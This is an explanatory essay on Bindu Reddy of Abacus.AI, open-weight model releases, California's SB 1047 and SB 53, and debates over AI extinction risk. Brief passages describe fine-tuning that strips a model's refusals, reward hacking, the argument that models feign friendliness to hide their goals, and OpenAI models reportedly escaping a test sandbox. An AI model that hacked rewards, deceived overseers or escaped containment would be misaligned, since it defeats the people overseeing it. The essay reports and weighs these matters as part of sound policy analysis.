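# Bindu Reddy's opposition to AI regulation and skepticism of AI existential risk

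## Who Bindu Reddy is and what the dispute over open models is about

Bindu Reddy is co-founder and chief executive of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI models and adapts some of them itself. Reddy publicly opposes restrictive AI regulation and is skeptical that AI threatens human survival. Both positions bear on a wider dispute over whether developers should be free to publish powerful models for anyone to download. The dispute reached California's legislature in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models that are very expensive to train to meet safety duties. The governor vetoed it that September.

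At Google, Reddy was head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Slides and Blogger. Reddy then co-founded and led Post Intelligence, which used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to build services for social media influencers. Uber bought the company. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, Reddy ran the organisation that launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, services that let companies create their own deep-learning models with little infrastructure of their own.

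Reddy then founded Abacus.AI with Arvind Sundararajan and Siddartha Naidu. It began as RealityEngines and took its present name in July 2020, when it raised $13 million from a group that included former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Introducing Reddy on a podcast, PeopleReign (2021) described the company's product as a platform for deploying neural networks trained on tabular data, the rows and columns of ordinary business records. Language models became the centre of the business only later.

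### Open-weight, closed and frontier models

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, all from Chinese companies. Reddy, like most people in the debate, usually calls such models "open source". The term is loose, since a developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data private and attaching conditions to the licence.

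A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini send their requests to the developer, which can watch for misuse, change the price or cut a customer off. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. At the end of 2026 the strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind.

In September 2026, Abacus.AI announced three fine-tunes (existing models trained further on new data) under the name Smaug in *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The largest, Smaug Agentic, starts from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. According to the model card (a developer's technical description of a release), *Smaug Agentic 2.8T*, Abacus.AI took records of long coding sessions in which a model used software tools, filtered them, and trained K3 to imitate the actions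 in them. It left the written reasoning out of the scoring, so the model could see its earlier thinking but did not learn to copy it. Smaug Agentic keeps Kimi K3's architecture and licence.

*Introducing the Smaug Line*, the company's research note, reports that Smaug Agentic scored 79.5 overall on a test called LiveBench, against 79.2 for Kimi K3. The main change was that the new model less often reasoned at enormous length without reaching an answer. Smaug Flash, a smaller fine-tune of a DeepSeek model, gained more. Its overall score rose from 74.2 to 77.4, and its score on multi-step coding tasks rose from 46.8 to 61.1. These improvements are useful for a business that runs such tasks all day. But the base models could already do most of what the Smaug models can do, and Abacus.AI had those base models because other companies published the weights.

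Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Abacus.AI offers a version of a Qwen model with its refusals removed, which the company's page *Open-Source Generative AI* recommends for satire, political criticism and harmless questions that look risky. The company warns that public-facing applications will need their own safety layer. Developers who publish a model's weights therefore can't be sure that its safeguards will survive, and much of the argument over regulation depends on that fact.

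### What Abacus.AI sells, and what it stands to gain

The company's main products offer many models through one subscription. People use ChatLLM directly. RouteLLM estimates how difficult each request is and forwards it to a suitable model, so that a simple question does not go to an expensive one. Customers can also choose from a list of more than 160 models. *RouteLLM API Reference* says that closed models are sold at the developer's own price with no markup, and open-weight models at about the lowest price available anywhere.

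In late 2026 Abacus.AI charged 10 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Smaug Flash, and $8 per million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Abacus.AI's cheapest router for coding sends text requests to Smaug Flash by default, while its general router chooses among four closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Demand for this kind of service grew in 2026. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a competing marketplace, were all open. OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. Two reasons for the demand are cost and fear of depending on one provider. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the software company Dataiku, told Fortune (2026) that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers want the freedom to switch providers or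 fall back on open-weight models.

So Abacus.AI has an interest in cheap open models that anyone can publish or alter without permission. A rule that discouraged their release would shrink the supply of base models for Smaug and remove the cheapest models from the company's router. Abacus.AI would still have closed models to sell, but it would be buying them from firms that also compete with it for customers. It also profits when those firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, improve their products, so a law that slowed all frontier development would cost it money even if open models were exempt. Its interest is in a wide choice of models at falling prices, which is slightly different from an interest in open models beating closed ones.

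Reddy's commercial interest is a reason to check her claims carefully, particularly for what they leave out, but it does not show that they are wrong. Closed developers have commercial interests too. If they ask for rules that their open competitors cannot afford to follow, they can be accused of regulatory capture, meaning that established firms have shaped the rules to their own advantage. Anyone who discounts Reddy's argument because of Abacus.AI's revenue should discount closed developers' arguments equally.

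### LiveBench

Abacus.AI also helps measure the models it sells. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models, and it becomes less reliable once those questions appear in training data, because a high score may then reflect memorization. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this by drawing questions from recent mathematics competitions, papers, news articles and datasets, replacing about a sixth of them each month, and keeping new questions private for a month. Every question has a known correct answer, so scoring does not rely on human or model judges. The original version had 18 tasks in six categories, from mathematics to following instructions, and no model reached 70%. The benchmark has since grown to seven categories, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record results, collected scores for 58 models across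 them.

Eight of the eighteen LiveBench authors listed Abacus.AI as their affiliation, including co-founder Naidu. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, took part from New York University. A footnote lists Abacus.AI as sponsor. Reddy is not an author, so when *Bindu Reddy*, a sponsored KDnuggets profile from February 2026, says she "runs LiveBench", it probably means that she runs the company behind it.

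A sponsor that enters its own models in the contest has an obvious conflict of interest, but it has limited room to exploit it because the questions, code and model answers become public. The paper's main table was presumably not rigged, since Dracarys2, an Abacus.AI fine-tune, came fourteenth of fifteen with a score of 50.1, well behind OpenAI's o1-preview at 64.7.

### The two camps

Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers often state their estimate of it as a probability, called "p(doom)". These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026 after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive label for people who take the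 risk seriously. It is a poor guide to what they believe, because it covers both people who expect extinction within a few years and people who think a 10% chance justifies a law. Reddy has also used "existential risk" to mean the prospect of America falling behind in AI.

Safety advocates want binding precautions against severe harm from advanced AI. They worry about open-weight models mainly because release is irreversible and, as Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) summarised the alarm, nobody can stop malicious use of a model once it is out. Open-model advocates want such models to stay legal and practical to release. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026), Ramaswamy and Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz make the commercial case, expecting start-ups and researchers to build on cheap tools that anyone can modify.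 Many people belong to both groups. EleutherAI, which set out to build and publish a large model resembling OpenAI's GPT-3, called AI safety possibly the most important problem of the day and argued that publication would help because more safety researchers could then study such a model. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, objected in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would make AI both less open and less safe. Opposition to a particular rule is therefore weak evidence of what a person thinks about extinction risk, so Reddy's views on regulation and on extinction need separate evidence.

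### What Reddy is on record as saying

That evidence is thinner than Reddy's prominence would suggest. Most of it consists of short posts on X, formerly Twitter, where Reddy had a reputation for provocation by 2021, when PeopleReign was recommending the "provocative tweets" to listeners. A post is good evidence that Reddy asserted something on a given day, but Reddy rarely defines terms in these posts or specifies which rules would be acceptable, and some posts are partly advertising. In one remark in the KDnuggets profile, which appears to be a post, Reddy urges readers in capital letters to cancel all their software subscriptions and buy a single platform for AI agents, which is what Abacus.AI sells.

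The interviews are longer, but few of them are independent. KDnuggets labels its profile as sponsored content and prints its quotations without dates. One quotation, about the safety record of open models, begins "Three years ago", so a reader cannot tell which year Reddy meant.

Reddy's fullest statement is an interview with Tom White on GeekWire, a technology news site. According to a disclaimer at the end, the site's newsroom and editorial staff had no part in it. The interview covers open models, competition with China and, briefly, Reddy's loss of sympathy with safety concerns. White introduces Reddy admiringly and never presses Reddy on a specific bill or safety argument. Two answers contain a rocket emoji, which suggests that somebody wrote or polished the text instead of transcribing speech. The interview is still the best source for how Reddy connects the arguments, if read as a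 prepared statement.

The interview is undated, but it probably took place in late January or early February 2026. Reddy calls Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, arguably the best open model available. Reddy also names Claude Opus 4.5 as the first choice for the hardest reasoning, and Anthropic released its successor, Opus 4.6, on 5 February. The end of this range is less certain than the start, because Reddy may have still preferred Opus 4.5 after Opus 4.6 came out.

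The archive site Texxr is a convenient place to search for Reddy's posts. Readers can then check the original post on X to confirm its wording and date and see what Reddy was replying to.

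## Licensing proposals and California's SB 1047

No dated statement by Reddy on licensing or SB 1047 is known, so the arguments below are those of the people named, not hers. The licensing proposals and the bill still show what kind of regulation opponents faced and how much of it would have applied to a company like Abacus.AI.

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs government permission before it builds or releases certain models. SB 1047 would not have required permission. Developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and the state could have sued them if they judged carelessly. Opponents often used the same arguments against both approaches, though some of those arguments applied to only one.

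### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to limiting the risks of increasingly powerful AI (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, 2023). He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other machines, and outside experts would check the results (testimony and transcript in Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023).

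Altman told the senators that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to apply, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. A regulator can estimate computing power before training starts, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. A capability threshold is closer to the dangers people fear, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists.

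Critics called the plan regulatory capture. Training a large model is already expensive, and Econlib's *Beware calls for AI regulation* argued that a licence would add a legal barrier, letting OpenAI keep competitors out by government order instead of by improving ChatGPT. A new company would have to pay for tests and lawyers and then wait for approval while OpenAI kept selling. The agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate.

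Supporters of regulation usually reply that a threshold spares small firms. Altman said at the hearing that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and that requirements only a company like OpenAI could meet would themselves be a danger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified and, like Altman, wanted an agency, warned that badly designed rules could shut out small players without making anyone safer.

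An exemption for small developers would protect a start-up that trains its own modest model, but it would do much less for a company that builds on a large model published by someone else. An agency that can revoke a licence will presumably want the developer to be able to withdraw the model, and nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A licensing regime could therefore exempt every small developer and still cut off the supply of large open-weight models. This objection seems stronger than the charge of regulatory capture, because it holds even if Altman's motives were good.

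Two years later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Altman reversed his position and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A critic could say that OpenAI wanted licences while it was far ahead and stopped wanting them when competitors caught up, but the politics in Washington had also changed. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's main AI order that January, and the senators running the hearing wanted to hear about beating China. The reversal is a good reason not to treat Altman's 2023 testimony as the settled view of the industry, or even of OpenAI.

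### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed both houses at the end of August, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). By then Wiener had amended it several times, and many complaints about the bill referred to older versions.

The final version of SB 1047 applied to a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and that computing cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists both competition and safety among the order's aims. A company that fine-tuned one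 of these large models took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* gives both dollar figures. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI system acting with little human supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, went through the near-final text clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). For a developer above the threshold, the main steps were these:

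1. Before training, secure the model against theft and build a way to shut it down. The shutdown duty covered the training run and the copies under the developer's control.
2. Write a safety plan that explains how the company will test the model, when it will refuse to release it, and what it will do about the possibility that other people modify it. Publish the plan with sensitive parts removed and give the attorney general access to the full version.
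3. Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially help to cause critical harm, and add safeguards. Do not release it if the risk is unreasonable.
4. From 2026, pay an outside auditor each year to check compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The standard for most of this was "reasonable care", a term from ordinary negligence law. It means the precautions a sensible developer would take, given how bad the harm could be and what it would cost to prevent. A developer that took those precautions and still had a disaster would not have broken the rule.

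Only the attorney general could sue for breaches of the safety duties. Once a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order to make a developer comply.

### A small company that fine-tunes a large model

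Suppose a company with twenty employees had downloaded an open-weight model in the summer of 2024 and spent $200,000 training it to handle insurance claims. Under SB 1047, the company's version would have been exempt if the original model was below the bill's computing threshold, as it almost certainly was. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest prominent open-weight model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold.

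If a later open-weight model did cross the threshold, the company's $200,000 would still be only 2% of the $10 million limit for fine-tuning. At $2.50 an hour for one of the leading chips of 2024, and with typical efficiency, $200,000 buys about 10²³ operations, hundreds of times fewer than the computing limit. The company would therefore owe the state no safety plan, audit or shutdown mechanism. A customer could still sue over a negligently handled claim under ordinary law, as they could without SB 1047.

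The bill placed no duty on the twenty-person company, but it could still have affected the company through the developer of the original model. The developer would have had to consider what modified versions might do, including versions it would never see. Since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, the developer's lawyers might have advised keeping the weights private or releasing only a smaller model. The company could not then have downloaded the full model.

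How likely this was depends on what courts would have counted as reasonable care for an open release, which no court ever decided. A developer could have published a model with some confidence if tests showed that it gave an attacker little real help, but not if they showed serious help with a biological weapon. Safety advocates would say that deterring such a release was the point of the bill.

### Would it have killed open models?

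Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, objected to the bill early, in a submission to its drafters dated 29 April 2024, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). He thought its definition of a regulated model was far too broad. He argued that a model is a general-purpose component whose developer cannot guarantee what people will later build with it. He wanted the state to regulate dangerous uses instead, and thought that open models make AI safer because more people can inspect them.

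Howard was right to worry about the definition in that version. It covered any model trained with 10²⁶ operations and any model expected to perform about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Training becomes more efficient every year, so a start-up might eventually have matched that performance for a few million dollars and been regulated like Google. In June, Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), called this "The Big Flip" and regretted it because the bill would no longer cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities. This was a real drawback, since in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million.

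Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected mainly to the shutdown requirement. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the argument was that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might be forced to switch off, and that academic researchers would suffer most. The bill's final text resolves most of this concern, because the requirement covered only copies "controlled by the developer". Meta, for example, would not have had to disable a copy of Llama on a Stanford server. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the "kill switch", the level of certainty about safety that the bill demanded, and the range of developers it covered among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

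Brookings also defended the bill's perjury provision. Earlier versions required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and some critics warned that an honest mistake could send a founder to prison. The warning was wrong, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, but it frightened people. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, ended the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm or imminent threat, and set the $10 million limit for fine-tuning. According to Mowshowitz's guide, Anthropic was behind many of these changes.

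The bill's supporters had reason to be annoyed at how people described it. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he was skeptical of the bill at first because people on Twitter claimed it would ban open-source AI, or all AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the text changed his mind.

Still, the amendments did not resolve one serious objection. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that a bill aimed at the largest companies might suppress the open models on which small businesses and independent researchers rely. He published this on 23 August, after the main amendments, and the limit on the shutdown duty does not address it. When deciding whether to release a model, developers also had to take reasonable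 care over modified versions. The Los Angeles Times understated the bill's reach by describing developers as liable for models they "directly control". *Open Letter* (2024), which asked for a veto, made a similar complaint about small businesses. The first of its 228 signatories is Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley, and Reddy is not among them.

The claim that SB 1047 would have killed open models is false for most of them, which were far below the bill's threshold. It is plausible for a few of the largest future releases from American companies. These have outsized importance because thousands of smaller models are derived from such releases.

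Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, had the more basic objection that the evidence did not show the feared dangers were coming. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Ball conceded that if they were, the amended bill would be among the gentlest ways to deal with them, but wrote that "public policy should react to known facts" and promised to reconsider if new evidence appeared. Redrafting the bill could not satisfy this objection, because it depends on whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting before one happens.

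### Who supported the bill, and the capture charge again

SB 1047 does not appear to have been an attempt by large AI companies to protect themselves, because most of them did not support it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as Alexander recounts in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

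In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped much unless a company also gave up its Californian customers, since the bill was meant to cover companies that offered their models in the state, wherever they were headquartered.

The line-up of supporters and opponents makes a deliberate plot by the leading companies very hard to believe. The bill could still have favoured closed developers, even though they lobbied against it. OpenAI could have complied while keeping its weights private, whereas Meta would have been responsible for a release it could not take back.

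### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described as an intense lobbying campaign. In the passages of his veto message collected in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Newsom objected to regulating models by size. He said small specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, and applied the same strict standards to large models whether they performed trivial tasks or made critical decisions.

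Newsom's first reason fits poorly with the campaign for a veto. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone, and Wiener had rewritten the threshold to do so. Newsom then faulted the bill for overlooking small models, which, taken literally, is an argument for regulating more developers. His second reason is stronger and close to Howard's preference for rules about uses, but it doesn't address a model that is dangerous because of what a malicious person might do with the weights.

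Mowshowitz also pointed out in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that Newsom wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, but vetoed a bill whose main effect would have been to make companies that spent $100 million on a model write and follow such protocols. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024), Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

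### What became law instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, co-led by Li. Wiener drew on its report for a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) covers the bill's history. The Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

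SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All developers above the computing threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The AI Safety Newsletter called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a fair description since SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, no compulsory audit and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

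That last omission matters a great deal to the company with the $200,000 fine-tune. The company is again exempt, because it has used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations itself. But now the developer of the original model can also publish the weights without taking on a new legal duty to prevent critical harm from strangers' modified versions. The developer has to write down how it manages the risk and follow what it wrote. Someone who opposed SB 1047 only because of its effect on open releases could comfortably accept SB 53.

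New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law. Companies now complain about having to follow several sets of rules, an objection that would apply even if no single law were harsh.

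Government permission came back into the debate in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that government should be able to block risky training. Frontier companies would also have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

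This plan goes well beyond SB 1047, and its power to block training resembles the licence Altman proposed in 2023. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would bind whichever company had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. The effect on open-weight models would depend largely on which training runs the government chose to block, since developers can't publish weights for models they weren't allowed to train.

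## The argument that predicted AI disasters have not happened

The case for rules like these depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and Reddy's main reason for doubting that one will happen is the record so far. In White's *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, the sponsored GeekWire interview, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI once considered GPT-3 too dangerous to release.
2. Anyone can now download far more powerful models.
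3. The disasters that people predicted have not happened.
4. Hypothetical dangers should therefore not hold back development or open release.

The KDnuggets profile gives a stronger version, that there has "literally been no danger whatsoever". The absence of disasters doesn't establish this, since a town can be in danger of flooding for ten years without a flood. The same profile lists deepfakes, misinformation and biased algorithms among the risks Reddy recognises, and reports her belief that large companies have good commercial reasons to deal with them. The "no danger" remark is therefore probably an exaggeration, and the interview's version is the fairer one to test.

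Reddy also says in the interview that she was "initially sympathetic" to safety concerns but lost that sympathy when the disasters failed to arrive. No known post about "doomers" shows when her view changed. In the KDnuggets remark, she says OpenAI refused to release GPT-3 "three years ago". GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so if she was counting from that year, the remark dates from about 2023 and she had lost her sympathy by then. A skeptic who changed sides because of evidence is more persuasive than one who never took the worry seriously, but the only evidence for Reddy's early sympathy is her own later account.

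### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The model that OpenAI held back was GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it that February as a system trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. The company at first published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. It could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs, but longer texts often descended into gibberish, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

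In a submission to the US government about open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of the misuse it feared: phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Its stated reasons did not include extinction.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, publishing larger and larger versions and looking for harm after each. Before releasing the largest, it reported a survey by Cornell researchers in which people rated the credibility of that version's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. It also warned that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. GPT-2's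 harmless record does not contradict that warning, which was about better models.

People still disagree about whether the caution was a mistake. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it as practice, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had none. In 2025 OpenAI came closer to the critics' view when it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution".

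Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been closely involved in the release, objected on X. He said OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Nolan reports that he called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Reddy's argument also puts the burden of proof on those who warn of danger.

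GPT-3's history partly supports Reddy. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. According to the OpenAI submission, the company did this because it needed revenue and because it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights, which it could never have withdrawn. Safety was therefore one reason for keeping GPT-3 closed, but the decision to sell access suggests that OpenAI did not consider the model too dangerous for the public to use.

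Any worry among OpenAI's leaders did not last long. In October 2022, Sam Altman emailed the board to propose that OpenAI publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman wanted to do this before Stability AI or another company did, and expected the release to make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

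Reddy's account of this history needs only a modest correction. OpenAI restricted two models partly because it feared misuse, much stronger models later became free, and no catastrophe followed.

One could object that precautions deserve some of the credit for the absence of disasters. OpenAI's submission describes how the company worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. This objection has limited force, though, because open-weight models surpassed both of those models some time ago, and anyone, including those hackers, can use them without supervision.

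### How much a clean record can prove

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, helps to show how far the record should reassure anyone. Consider three possibilities, with invented numbers chosen only to illustrate the reasoning:

- **No danger:** free models never cause a catastrophe, however capable they become.
- **Early danger:** models at GPT-3's level are enough to cause one.
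- **Later danger:** only models more capable than today's can cause one.

Someone who knows nothing of the record might start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for these possibilities. If there is no danger, or only later danger, a quiet record up to now is certain. If there is early danger, a quiet record is unlikely, say 10%, but still possible because a catastrophe might take time or luck. Each new probability is the starting probability times the chance of a quiet record under that possibility, divided by the sum of these products, which is 0.775.

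| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 50% | 1 | 0.500 | 65% |
| Early danger | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 3% |
| Later danger | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 32% |

Reddy is right that the absence of the predicted disasters matters. It lowers the probability of early danger from 25% to about 3%, and the total probability that free models ever cause a catastrophe from 50% to about 35%, so anyone who was frightened of GPT-3 should be less frightened now.

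But the odds of no danger against later danger were 2 to 1 at the start and are still 2 to 1. The quiet years were equally likely under both hypotheses, so they are not evidence for one over the other. The probability of later danger even rises a little, because early danger has become so unlikely. Different starting numbers would change the final percentages, but the quiet years would still not change the odds between these two hypotheses.

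A skeptic needs a different kind of argument to dismiss later danger. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and machine learning teacher, offered one in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. Ng could not see any way for AI to cause human extinction, and thought the fear resembled old panics about novels, cars and elevators. If no one can describe a plausible route to catastrophe, later danger deserves a low probability regardless of what has happened since GPT-3. Ng respected some of the scientists who disagreed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and said he would talk to people on the other side to make sure he understood the risk. Reddy reaches a similar view of extinction, but bases it on the absence of the predicted disasters so far.

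### Testing a danger that is always in the future

Skeptics can fairly complain that if safety advocates respond to every harmless release by predicting that the next model will cause the catastrophe, no record of harmless releases could ever count as evidence against them.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they too have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the weaker AI systems that exist now, rather than proof from a superintelligent AI that does not exist, and they think the book offers no such theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever find it plotting to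 kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of a model's real goals, because developers train models to appear friendly whatever those goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. They say the suspicion could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

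They also dispute the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. According to the book, engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to resist them, and those methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, during which developers can find and fix problems. They point out that Microsoft is already hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage.

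The essay drew replies when a reader reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, skeptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, discussed the idea that AI becomes dangerous only at some specific point, and already assumed that GPT-3 had hurt nobody and that GPT-4 probably wouldn't either. It is therefore unfair to suggest that safety advocates invented the idea of later danger once GPT-3 proved harmless. When people conclude from the lack of harm so far that they can wait, safety advocates usually answer that every popular chatbot attracts money and competitors, which leaves less time to prepare.

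The skeptics' complaint is a good one against anyone who refuses to say which models would be dangerous, but it is much weaker against someone who does say. Suppose a safety advocate divides the 32% from the example equally among the next four generations of models, 8 points each. Each generation that circulates freely for years without a catastrophe should lose most of its 8 points, as GPT-3's level did. The belief is testable if the advocate lets the total fall, but Barnett and colleagues are right if the advocate keeps moving the lost points further into the future.

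But a failed test of this kind could be a catastrophe, so it would be much better to learn from smaller signs that would be more common if the danger were growing. Barnett and colleagues seem open to such evidence, since they think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. One of their examples is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

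### Signs of danger so far

In July 2026, some months after Reddy's interview, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They signed it after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

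Such an escape is more relevant to later danger than anything GPT-3 did, because safety advocates fear that people will lose control of capable systems. But it is weak evidence that the models wanted to harm anyone. A model might leave a sandbox because it found an unexpected route to the goal its testers had set, or because the sandbox was faulty. A skeptic can add that people noticed the escape and could learn from it, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

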